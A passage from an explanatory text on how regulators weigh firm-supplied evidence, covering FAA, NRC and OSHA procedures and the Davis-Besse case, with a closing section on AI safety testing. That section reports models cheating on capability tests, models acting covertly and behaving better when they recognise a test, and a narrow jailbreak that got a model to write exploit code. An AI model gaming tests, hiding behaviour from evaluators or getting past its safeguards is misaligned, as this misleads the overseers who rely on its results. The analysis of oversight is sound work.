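These approvals solved the problem only temporarily. The final replacement, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2023), came out that May. The agency decided that the monthly lists would be unworkable after June because 5G was spreading across most of the country. It also set a level of interference that altimeters had to tolerate. Bombardier, an aircraft manufacturer, asked whether aircraft with earlier approvals would be considered compliant. The FAA expected that they would, but still wanted data to prove it because it had granted the approvals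 before setting the level. An operator could therefore have to submit evidence again even though its equipment had not changed.

New analysis also helped the airlines. In January the FAA proposed to let aircraft that met the limit make the restricted landings only at airports with special protection from 5G signals. By May it found that interference was less likely than expected, partly because of the masts' locations and the flat land around most airports. It therefore allowed those aircraft to make these landings throughout the contiguous US, as long as the phone companies kept to their voluntary limits on transmissions.

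The same procedure matters when a directive grounds aircraft. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug came off a Boeing 737-9 in flight, and the FAA banned similar aircraft from flying until operators had inspected them and made any necessary repairs. Boeing wrote to the agency two days after the emergency directive, and the FAA approved a way to comply in a letter headed *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51*. An airline that could get its aircraft back by inspecting them would have gained little from appealing the ban.

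### What other regulators want the firm to prove

The NRC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, also allow departures from their rules, but they set different conditions.

| Route | What the firm has to show | Can high cost support the request? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAA alternative | An acceptable level of safety | Not by itself |
| NRC exemption | No undue risk to the public, and a special circumstance | Yes, if it is well above what the NRC expected or what similar firms pay |
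| OSHA permanent variance | Protection at least as good as under the standard | Not by itself |

*Specific exemptions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the NRC's test for an exemption. An exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with national defence and security. The firm must also show that one of six special circumstances applies. The owner of Corley Bend could argue that the plant achieves the purpose of the flood rule without a higher wall because its pumps stand on a bluff. It could also argue that building the wall on its site would cost far more than it cost other plants.

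Even if the owner shows all this, the NRC "may" grant the exemption under the regulation but doesn't have to. The regulation covers only exemptions from regulations, so if the NRC had sent Corley Bend an individual order, the owner would have to ask the NRC to change the order instead.

OSHA calls permission to depart from a standard a variance. For a permanent variance, OSHA says the employer must prove that its method is more likely than not to protect workers as well as the standard does (a "preponderance of the evidence"). OSHA may inspect the workplace to check. A temporary variance gives an employer more time to comply, but *What is a variance?*, an archived OSHA fact sheet from 2008, says that being unable to afford the work is not a valid reason for one.

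OSHA's test is the strictest of the three on paper, because the alternative must match the standard. The NRC can accept some loss of safety if the remaining risk is not undue. The FAA's word, "acceptable", leaves the technical office more room for judgement, which helps a firm with an unusual solution but makes the result harder to predict.

OSHA also grants experimental variances, which let an employer test a new way of controlling a hazard and collect evidence under controlled conditions before asking for a permanent change. This addresses the problem GlaxoSmithKline faced when the FDA ended the trial that could have shown whether the agency's restrictions on rosiglitazone were justified. The method still has to be safe enough to try on workers, so OSHA will generally need to assess the site.

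### When an alternative is better than an appeal

A firm that proposes an equivalent measure accepts the regulator's aim and disputes only how to achieve it. It doesn't have to prove that the regulator made a mistake, and the people who decide are usually engineers who can follow its test results. In court, a judge presented with the same results might defer to the regulator on technical questions.

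Suppose the eighth metre of wall at Corley Bend would cost $3 million and watertight doors $800,000. The owner thinks the NRC is 80 percent likely to accept the doors. If it refuses, the owner will build the wall.

expected cost of proposing the doors = 0.8 × $800,000 + 0.2 × $3 million = $1.24 million

A successful appeal would save the whole $3 million. Before lawyers' fees, it would need about a 59 percent chance of success to save as much on average as offering an equivalent measure. The owner should prefer the appeal if the evidence makes success that likely, or if every alternative costs nearly as much as the wall.

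The approach has drawbacks. The firm normally has to prove that its alternative works, so weak evidence counts against the firm. The officials judging the proposal may work in the office that wrote the requirement. If the river can never reach seven metres, even the cheaper doors are a waste of money. An owner that believes this should consider appealing as well, and should state in its proposal that it still disputes the flood estimate.

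Testing can also cost more than some firms can afford. Anyone can ask the FAA who holds an approved alternative to a directive, but the agency won't release the technical details, and the holder can charge other operators for using its method. This rewards the firm that paid for the tests, but a small airline may have to choose between paying a competitor and repeating the work.

### Whether the requirement waits for the appeal

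A firm that proposes an alternative must normally still comply with the original requirement unless it gets a stay. Countries differ on whether stays are automatic.

In Britain, an improvement notice gives a firm a deadline for fixing a breach of safety law. An appeal suspends the notice immediately, under the statute that the High Court quoted in the Rotary Yorkshire case. A prohibition notice, like the one on Chevron's helideck stairs, stays in force during an appeal unless the firm asks the tribunal to suspend it and the tribunal agrees.

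This is a sensible starting point, because an inspector who gives a firm two months to fix something has already decided that the repair can wait a little. But a firm with a poor case can appeal just to delay an expensive repair.

US federal courts generally leave the requirement in force unless the firm persuades them to suspend it. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case, the Supreme Court set out four questions:

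- Has the applicant made a strong showing that it is likely to win?
- Will it suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
- Would a stay substantially injure others with an interest in the case?
- Where does the public interest lie?

When a court decides whether to grant a stay, the two most important factors are whether the firm is likely to win its case and whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the stay. The other two factors, harm to other parties and the public interest, merge when the government is the opponent. A firm may find it hard to show irreparable harm, because courts do not usually treat a loss of money as irreparable. The firm can reply that it has no way to recover the money from the regulator, but judges have disagreed about how much weight this deserves.

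### The NRC's "adequate evidence" test

The NRC is stricter about orders that take effect immediately. The presiding officer can't stay one, so the owner can only ask the officer to set aside its immediate effect for lack of adequate evidence.

The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) defines adequate evidence as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant)", a definition it takes from a 2005 licensing board decision. The agency's staff therefore need solid evidence, but they don't have to show that they are more likely right than wrong. In the 2005 case, they needed such evidence that the firm had broken a requirement and that the breach was either wilful or risky enough to call for immediate action.

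The owner files its motion with sworn statements or other evidence, and the staff have five days to reply. The presiding officer generally decides within 15 days. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders*, the officer can hear witnesses, but the owner can't use subpoenas or demand the staff's documents, so it has to rely largely on evidence it already holds. If the officer upholds the order's immediate effect, that ruling is the agency's final decision on that question, and the owner can consider going to court.

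The test may seem too easy for the staff to pass. In 1992 the Commission acknowledged that someone could lose a job while contesting an order, but it put public health and safety first. Whether that is the right choice depends on how much harm would come from enforcing an unjustified order compared with delaying a justified one.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Suppose inspectors think the dam above Corley Bend is cracking, and the NRC orders the plant to shut down at once. The shutdown costs the owner $1 million a day. If the inspectors are right, each day of operation carries a 1-in-2,500 chance that the dam will fail and cause a release that does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is therefore $4 million a day. If they are wrong, running the plant does no harm.

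Let *p* be the probability that the order is right. The expected daily loss from each kind of mistake is:

- without a stay: (1 − *p*) × $1 million
- with a stay: *p* × $4 million

| Probability that the order is right | Expected loss without a stay | Expected loss with a stay | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $900,000 | $400,000 | Stay |
| 20% | $800,000 | $800,000 | Equal |
| 50% | $500,000 | $2 million | No stay |
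| 90% | $100,000 | $3.6 million | No stay |

The two are equal when *p* is the firm's daily loss divided by the sum of the two daily figures. Here that is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, so an order that is 30 percent likely to be right should stay in force even though it is probably mistaken. This is the best argument for letting NRC staff win with less than a preponderance of the evidence.

The answer is very different for a slow hazard. Suppose the dam is sound, and the NRC is instead worried about a once-in-10,000-years river flood that would cause the same release. The expected harm is then $1 million a year, or about $2,700 a day. A shutdown would still cost $1 million a day, so a stay would be cheaper unless the order was at least 99.7 percent likely to be right. The British distinction between the two types of notice roughly follows this difference in urgency.

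The calculation leaves out some important things. It counts the shutdown as a loss only if the order is wrong, but customers lose the electricity either way. Counting that loss in both cases raises the threshold for the cracking dam from 20 to 25 percent. Giving safety ten times the weight of money, as a British regulator might, would lower it to about 2 percent. If the plant needs the measure for adequate protection, US nuclear law does not let the owner argue that the cost is too high.

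The two sides can also dispute the inputs, as in any cost-benefit analysis, and nobody can measure *p* directly. A judge can still ask what threshold their figures imply, and whether the evidence puts *p* clearly above or below it.

A quick ruling limits the harm from a mistake in either direction. If the order to shut Corley Bend is wrong, the owner loses $15 million if a ruling lifts it after 15 days, but $730 million if that takes two years. Refusing stays is therefore easier to defend when the hearing is quick. At the NRC, however, even a quick ruling for the owner doesn't take effect until the Commission acts.

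A construction order is different because most of the loss comes at the start. A stay is of little use once the owner has spent $3 million on a wall, so the owner has to seek one before construction begins.

### Using temporary protection to support a stay

A firm can improve its chances of a stay by reducing the risk while the stay is in effect. Suppose Corley Bend's owner could install temporary flood barriers that would prevent nine in ten of the releases caused by a dam failure. The expected harm from running the plant under a mistaken stay would fall from $4 million to $400,000 a day. The threshold would rise from 20 to about 71 percent, so a stay would be the better choice even if the order were slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

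Some regulators can approve an arrangement like this themselves. OSHA can issue an interim order that lets an employer continue under existing conditions while the agency considers a variance. The employer must tell its workers. The NRC can grant a temporary exemption under its special circumstances provision to a firm that has made good-faith efforts to comply.

Under an immediately effective NRC order, the owner would have to propose the barriers to the agency's staff and ask them to relax the order. The staff would want proof that the barriers could withstand the flood, so the owner should test them in advance.

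## Judging evidence that the firm controls

The owner of Corley Bend has tested its temporary flood barriers and reports that they held. NRC staff now have to decide how far to trust a test that the owner designed, paid for and stands to profit from. They can't ignore it, because nobody else has tested the barriers. But the owner knows things the staff don't, such as whether the barriers leaked in an earlier trial. Economists call this an information asymmetry.

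In 2001 the NRC faced the same difficulty at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and trusted the operator too far.

### The inspection that FirstEnergy wanted to delay

An 80-ton steel cap called the vessel head closes the top of the reactor at Davis-Besse. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through it to carry the control rods. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can eat away ordinary steel if it leaks.

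In spring 2001 the operator of another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks running around some of its nozzles. A nozzle with such a crack could break off and shoot out of the head, letting cooling water escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Davis-Besse was one of only two of these reactors without plans to meet the date, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office.

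Its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant shut for refuelling in spring 2002, because stopping early would be expensive and waste fuel. The company told the NRC that inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 had found no leaking nozzles.

Crews had seen only part of the head during those inspections. They had to push a camera through five-by-seven-inch openings, and deposits of boric acid blocked much of the view. FirstEnergy had put off improving the access for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost.

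A government expert later counted the nozzles visible in the videos. His figures appear in a 2010 appeals court opinion on the conviction of David Geisen, an engineering manager at the plant. NRC staff attached the opinion to a filing (NRC, 2010).

| Inspection | Nozzles FirstEnergy claimed, out of 69 | Visible on the video | Visible well enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
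| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

FirstEnergy's letter said only that staff had "viewed" the nozzles in 1998 and 2000, so the third column, not the last, is a fair measure of whether those claims were false. The gap is widest for 2000, the most recent inspection.

The safety argument depended most on the claim that no nozzle was leaking in 1996, which came from an inspection in which a quarter of the nozzles were not visible. FirstEnergy reasoned from this claim that a crack could have started no earlier than May 1996. It calculated that the crack would take seven and a half years to grow beyond a safe size, so it would not reach that point before late 2003.

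The NRC asked for more, and on 8 November 2001 Geisen showed its staff excerpts from the videos. Allen Hiser, one of the NRC staff present, testified that Geisen held the remote control and jumped from place to place in the footage. Geisen did not show the 2000 video and, according to Hiser, said it was even worse. Geisen testified that he had shown all of the 1996 video. Hiser did not know whether Geisen had meant to skip the bad parts, but when Hiser watched the tapes again in 2002, he saw far more boric acid than he had expected.

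### Why the NRC agreed to wait

The NRC's staff had meanwhile drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December, and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. A week later, the staff asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer to shut down on 16 February instead of 31 March, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling by hand.

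One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing". The staff had thought the operator would be a real help, on the understanding that this person would have no other duties, but FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone who already had other duties.

The NRC also estimated that a cracked nozzle had about a 1 in 50 chance per year of causing a loss of cooling water, and that such a loss had about a 1 in 370 chance of damaging the core.

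1/50 × 1/370 = about 1 in 18,500 a year

The NRC converted this to about 1 in 200,000 for the seven extra weeks, though simple division gives closer to 1 in 140,000. FirstEnergy, the operator, had supplied the second number and some of the information behind the first, so the NRC's estimate relied partly on the operator's evidence.

GAO hired three engineering professors to check the estimate. They concluded that it was too low because it left out corrosion, and that it was probably too uncertain to be of much use. Even uncorrected, the estimate was more than five times the increase in risk that the NRC generally accepted when a firm asked to change its licence. The NRC (2004) replied that GAO was wrong to say the estimate exceeded accepted levels. Its officials also argued that the risk would last only seven weeks.

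Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. In March workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head, where boric acid from a leaking nozzle had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained at that spot. The lining was not designed to withstand the reactor's pressure, and it had started to bulge. If it had burst and the emergency systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

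### What the investigators found

The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002. The agency's chairman quoted the findings in an angry reply, Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. The Inspector General had concluded that:

- a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision to allow the delay;
- the December deadline had no scientific basis, so the staff could not defend it when someone asked why that date was safer than the next day;
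- the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant;
- the official responsible for the draft order said he had never intended to issue it, because he thought he lacked the legal grounds;
- the staff did not fully understand the measures FirstEnergy had offered, and did not write down why they accepted them.

The commissioners unanimously rejected the first four findings and accepted part of the last. Meserve wrote that the staff had agreed there was no significant safety concern about the nozzles, and that the cracks found in 2002 were the size and type they had predicted. Nobody had known about the cavity, so he thought it unfair to judge the decision by it.

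GAO could not settle the argument about money because the NRC had kept no record of the key meetings. It agreed with the Inspector General about proof. The NRC thought it needed direct evidence of a leak to order a shutdown for breach of the plant's leakage limit, but nobody could get that evidence without shutting down the plant. Meserve answered that the draft order rested on a possible hazard, which did not require such proof.

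Meserve had a point about hindsight. The staff's prediction about the cracks was sound, and the cavity was a different hazard. But the staff already had reason to doubt what FirstEnergy told them. The same manufacturer had built six other reactors of this kind, and all six had cracked nozzles and leaks. FirstEnergy did not control that evidence because it came from other plants.

### Allowing for tests that nobody sees

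Geisen's excerpts are an example of selection, which can mislead a regulator even when every result it sees is genuine. The effect can be large, as it was with the barriers at Corley Bend.

Suppose safe barriers pass a test 90 percent of the time and unsafe ones pass 30 percent of the time. Before the test, NRC staff think the two are equally likely. They require a single test, and the barriers pass. The chance that they are safe is now:

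0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent

Now suppose the owner can run the test five times and report only its best result. Safe barriers will almost certainly pass at least once:

1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999

But unsafe barriers will usually pass at least once as well:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832

The owner reports a pass, and the chance that the barriers are safe is:

0.99999 / (0.99999 + 0.832) = 55 percent

The owner has told the staff nothing false, but they have learned very little. The more attempts the owner can hide, the less the staff can conclude from its best result.

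| Attempts the owner may have made | Chance the barriers are safe after it reports a pass |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 51% |

The staff can learn much more if the owner must report all five results. Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by three, because safe barriers are three times as likely to pass as unsafe ones, and each failure divides the odds by seven. Four passes and one failure therefore give odds of 81 to 7, or a 92 percent chance that the barrier is safe. One pass and four failures give odds of 3 to 2,401, or about a 0.1 percent chance. If the owner could choose what to report, it could show the staff the same single pass in both cases.

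The chance of a leak before any inspection matters too. At Davis-Besse, it should have been put well above even. Six reactors out of six had leaks, and a common rule of thumb, which adds one imaginary reactor with a leak and one without, puts the chance that the next one leaks at seven in eight. If an inspection were as reliable as the barrier test, a clean result from one required inspection would raise the chance of no leak from 12.5 to 30 percent. A clean result that the firm had picked from five inspections would raise it to only about 15 percent.

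These calculations assume the attempts are independent. If every test has the same flaw, such as a test tank too shallow to put the barriers under real pressure, unsafe barriers may pass all five, and even a full record will be misleading.

A decision-maker rarely knows how many attempts a firm has made, but can ask how much each one costs. An owner that has to build a new tank for each trial has probably not run ten of them. Rewatching an old video or choosing another extract takes little time or money, so a firm could have done either many times.

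### Rules that limit selection

A regulator can set the test before anyone sees a result. Chevron's strength test and the recheck of the RECORD trial both worked partly because the test was set in advance. In 2001 the NRC asked in advance for an examination of every nozzle, with no deposits blocking the view. FirstEnergy instead submitted three old, partial inspections and argued that together they covered the whole reactor head. The NRC could have rejected this substitute.

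A more basic weakness of fixing the test is that it addresses only the question somebody thought to ask. The NRC's predictions about cracks were right, but it had not asked whether the head was corroding.

The regulator can also require the firm to disclose all significant information. Section 50.9 of the NRC's regulations, *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), requires whatever a firm gives the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The firm must also report, within two working days, any information it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety, unless another rule already requires that report.

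The duty to volunteer information is weaker than it looks, because a firm breaches it only if it withholds information that it has itself identified as significant. Suppose an engineer at Corley Bend notices water behind a barrier and records it as routine maintenance. The owner may not have breached the duty, because nobody there decided that the water was significant.

Disclosure can also produce more documents than anyone reads. GAO found that a nuclear plant typically writes several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention. The NRC told GAO that it had to rely heavily on firms for complete and accurate information. GAO replied that the NRC should not rely too much on the rule.

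Someone independent can repeat the test. If the staff at Corley Bend ran their own second test and the barriers passed both, the chance that the barriers are safe would rise from 75 to 90 percent. Repeating a test is expensive when it interrupts the business. At Davis-Besse, an independent check would have required the shutdown that FirstEnergy was trying to postpone.

An easier check is to compare what a firm tells different audiences. After the cavity was discovered, FirstEnergy told the NRC that it had developed over years. The company later filed an insurance claim and commissioned a report from a consultant, Exponent, which concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. The NRC's inspectors at the plant learned of the report in February 2007. When the NRC asked FirstEnergy to explain the difference, the company replied without trying to reconcile the two timelines.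 The insurance report might have been correct, but a regulator that had read only one of the two documents would not have known that the timelines conflicted.

### Inspectors on the site

The NRC keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, so it does not depend entirely on what firms send to its headquarters. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had seen several of the signs. During the 2000 refuelling, someone showed one of them a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel head. Inspectors also knew that boric acid was clogging the air monitors.

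They did not realise what this meant and did not pass all of it on to colleagues who might have understood it. GAO also found that the NRC inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. That rating was based partly on inspections that had missed the problem, so it was a poor reason to look less closely.

Access is therefore most useful when inspectors know which signs matter and have someone to report them to. It also helps if they can examine original material without the firm choosing what they see. Hiser could have learned in November 2001 what he learned in 2002 if he had watched the complete tapes and controlled the playback himself.

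### What the false statements cost

In April 2005 the NRC proposed fining FirstEnergy $5,450,000 for violations at its Davis-Besse reactor, the largest single fine the agency had ever proposed (NRC, *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations*, 2005). Very little of it was for misleading the agency. According to NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), $5 million was for running the reactor with a leak, $120,000 was for inaccurate answers about the nozzles, and $110,000 was for inaccurate records of cleaning and inspecting the reactor head. The last two amounts were each the legal maximum for one violation on one day. The agency said it would have ordered action if it had known about the leak.

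In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid criminal prosecution. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The $28 million was in addition to the $5.45 million the company had already paid, as the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reported.

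Three people also stood trial. A jury convicted Geisen on three of the counts against him, and he received four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). The same jury acquitted Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the company's answers. Another jury convicted Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had led the 2000 cleaning, and the appeals court found the evidence against him sufficient (Gibbons, 2010, *United States v. Siemaszko*). The NRC (2005) had already barred him from work at the plants it licenses.

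When several people draft and sign a document, it can be hard to show what any one of them knew. The trial judge called Geisen's conviction "a close case". Everyone agreed that the statements were false, but the prosecution had to prove that Geisen knew they were, and he said he didn't. The first draft of one letter claimed that crews had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles in 2000. After a colleague objected, the figure became "majority", and then Siemaszko explained that he meant 90 percent.

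The Department of Justice said that the financial penalty reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had gained from the delay. A penalty equal to the gain is too small to deter a firm that expects to avoid discovery. Suppose a false statement earns a firm $28 million and the chance of discovery is one in four. A $28 million penalty then costs the firm $7 million on average, leaving it an average gain of $21 million. The firm would break even only if the penalty were $112 million. Discovery can depend on luck, as it did at Davis-Besse, where workers found the cavity only because a nozzle happened to move during the inspection.

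FirstEnergy lost much more from the two-year shutdown caused by the cavity than it paid in penalties. A firm that misleads its regulator about a hazard but is lucky enough to have no damage would avoid that loss.

### What a firm's silence suggests

A regulator can also draw conclusions from what a firm leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) develop the economic argument that withholding information implies that the information is bad.

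Suppose ten plants have flood barriers, and an independent laboratory has given each barrier a different score from 1 to 10. Owners can keep their scores private but can't fake them. If every owner stays silent, the NRC will assume that each barrier has the average score, 5.5. Owners with scores of 6 or more will then publish, because their scores are above that average. The NRC now knows that the remaining scores are between 1 and 5 and assumes 3, so the owners with 4 and 5 publish too. This continues until the only silent owner is the one with a score of 1, who gains nothing by publishing because the NRC can already infer the score.

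The NRC can treat a missing score as a low one only if it knows that the owner has a score and would have no other reason to hide it. If regulators could always make this inference, they would hardly need disclosure rules.

Suppose an owner that has tested its barriers once will report a pass and hide a failure. If the owner reports nothing, the NRC can't tell whether the barriers failed or were never tested.

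| Chance that the owner has run the test | Chance the barriers are safe if it says nothing |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 10% | 48% |

If the staff are certain that the owner has run the test, its silence counts against it as much as a reported failure would. If the owner probably hasn't run it, its silence leaves the staff nearly back at even odds. A firm can therefore protect itself by not testing, or by leaving people unsure whether it has. The duty in section 50.9 to volunteer significant information leaves the same gap, because it covers only what the firm has identified.

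Criminal law partly closes this gap. The judge in Geisen's case told the jury that it could convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. The appeals court approved the instruction but repeated that courts should use it sparingly, because a jury could mistake carelessness for guilt. Requiring the test is simpler for a regulator, and a missing result can then only mean that the firm failed the test or broke the rule.

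A firm may also have an innocent reason for withholding a result. It may want to protect a trade secret, or its lawyers may worry that customers will sue over a result that experts would consider harmless. Publishing a full report on how an attacker could get past a plant's defences would be dangerous. Firms can sometimes show such results to the regulator in confidence, and a firm that refuses to do so has a much weaker excuse for withholding them.

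### Test results from AI developers

Evidence about AI comes mostly from the firms that build it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers disclose so little about their testing that checking safety falls largely to the developers themselves, or to evaluators they hire to test the finished product.

One proposed answer is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) borrows the idea from industries such as nuclear power. The developer has the burden of proof, and an independent reviewer checks the argument. Critics of safety cases in other industries say these cases can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and just as hard to review.

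A safety case can't rest on a clean record alone. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define an unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or more that an event kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule used for Corley Bend's sediment cores, a developer would need 30 million years without such an event to rule out a risk that high with 95 percent confidence. The developer has to argue from tests instead, for example by showing that the model isn't capable of causing the harm.

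Selection is a bigger problem with these tests than with flood barriers, because a developer can often rerun one easily with a different prompt, setting or model version. It might make ten attempts in an afternoon, and a pass picked from those ten provides almost no evidence.

The scoring of a test can matter as much as the number of attempts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate can depend on how METR scores cheating, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

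Neither answer is obviously right. A model that cheats has not shown it can do the work, but it may have shown a different ability that a regulator should worry about. A developer that wants to avoid a rule for highly capable models would prefer 11.3 hours, and one trying to impress customers would prefer 270. The regulator should choose the scoring rule before the test and also ask for the results under the other rules. METR's figures are useful because they show the whole range.

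AI tests have another weakness, because a model, unlike a flood barrier, may recognise that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised a test, and they acted covertly less often in those cases. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

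The barrier figures give an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose an unsafe model recognises half of its tests and always passes those, while passing the rest 30 percent of the time. Its overall pass rate is 65 percent. If a safe model still passes 90 percent of the time, a single required test gives:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.65) = 58 percent

If a model recognises a safety test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the result is almost as misleading as if the firm had picked its best result from five, even though the firm has done nothing wrong. Disclosing every result would not fix this, and independent repetition would help only if the new tests were harder for the model to recognise. Records of how the model behaves in ordinary use would give a regulator better evidence, but the developer holds those too.

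### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to the idea in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In early October both promises were less than a month old, so there was no track record to judge.

Embedded evaluators would resemble the NRC's inspectors. They could watch a company develop a model, whereas a contractor that tests only the finished product sees what the company gives it. They might see failed tests as well as passes, which would directly address selective reporting of results. They could also compare what the company's engineers tell one another with what the company tells the public.

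How much they achieve will depend on the terms. The most important are:

- whether the evaluators can see all test results and internal records, or only those the company selects;
- who chooses and pays them, and whether the company can dismiss them;
- whether they can report a danger to the government or the public without the company's consent;
- whether the company has to wait for their view before it releases a model.

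NRC inspectors have a legal right to be at the plant, and the NRC can shut it down. An evaluator invited in by an AI developer has no such right and no agency with that power behind them. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would rely on licensed verifiers instead. Davis-Besse shows that even someone with good terms of access can fail to recognise the evidence in front of them.

### When the regulator keeps its evidence secret

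Sometimes the regulator has information that the firm doesn't. Suppose an informant tells the government that saboteurs plan to blow up the dam above the Corley Bend plant. The NRC orders the plant to shut down but won't explain why, because that could expose the informant. The US government likewise did not disclose its grounds for the 2026 order against Claude Fable 5.

The government may have a good reason for secrecy, but it means the firm cannot correct a mistake that only the firm could spot. For example, the informant might have named a contractor who stopped working at the dam three years ago without the NRC knowing. The owner could quickly point this out if it knew what the informant had said.

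An agency can also select its evidence, even in good faith, because its staff tend to focus on the most alarming report. Suppose the NRC secretly runs the barrier test five times and tells a judge only about the worst result. A failure in a single required test would put the chance that the barriers are unsafe at 87.5 percent. But safe barriers fail at least one of five tests about 41 percent of the time, so a failure picked from five tests puts that chance at only 71 percent.

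US courts have required some disclosure in such cases. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind the order, but no right to see the classified evidence. Such disclosure helps a company most when the mistake is in the unclassified evidence.

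Britain uses special advocates in some national security cases. These are lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue against it on the excluded party's behalf. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss the case with that party without permission. At Corley Bend, a special advocate could argue that the informant was unreliable but couldn't ask the owner whether the contractor still worked at the dam.

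A summary is often more useful to the firm. The NRC could tell the owner that it fears someone with access to the dam will sabotage it, without describing the informant. The owner could then supply a list of everyone with access and offer to post guards. If even a summary would reveal too much, a judge can read the file in private and ask how many other reports the agency received and whether any contradicted the one it relied on.

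## The 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and how it was lifted

On 9 June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic restricted it to organisations that defend computer systems, about 150 of them according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had both back in service by 1 July, a much shorter wait than Exelon, Chevron or GlaxoSmithKline had for relief from their regulators.

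Anthropic used two of the responses open to the owner of Corley Bend. It disputed the requirement, arguing that the bypass that prompted the order gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, and it offered a new safeguard as a different form of protection. It also made promises about future models, which makes it harder to tell why the government lifted the order.

### From the release to the order

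Before the release, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower bypass. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

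Press reports are the main source for what happened next. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called the Treasury Secretary. The White House asked the National Security Agency to check the finding, and the agency concluded that someone could remove the safeguards. eWeek reports that the White House phoned Anthropic at about 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it roughly an hour and a half to disable the models. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that President Trump approved the decision.

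The formal letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It relied on export control law, which lets the government require a licence before a firm sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving such technology to a foreign national inside the US can also count as an export, so the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

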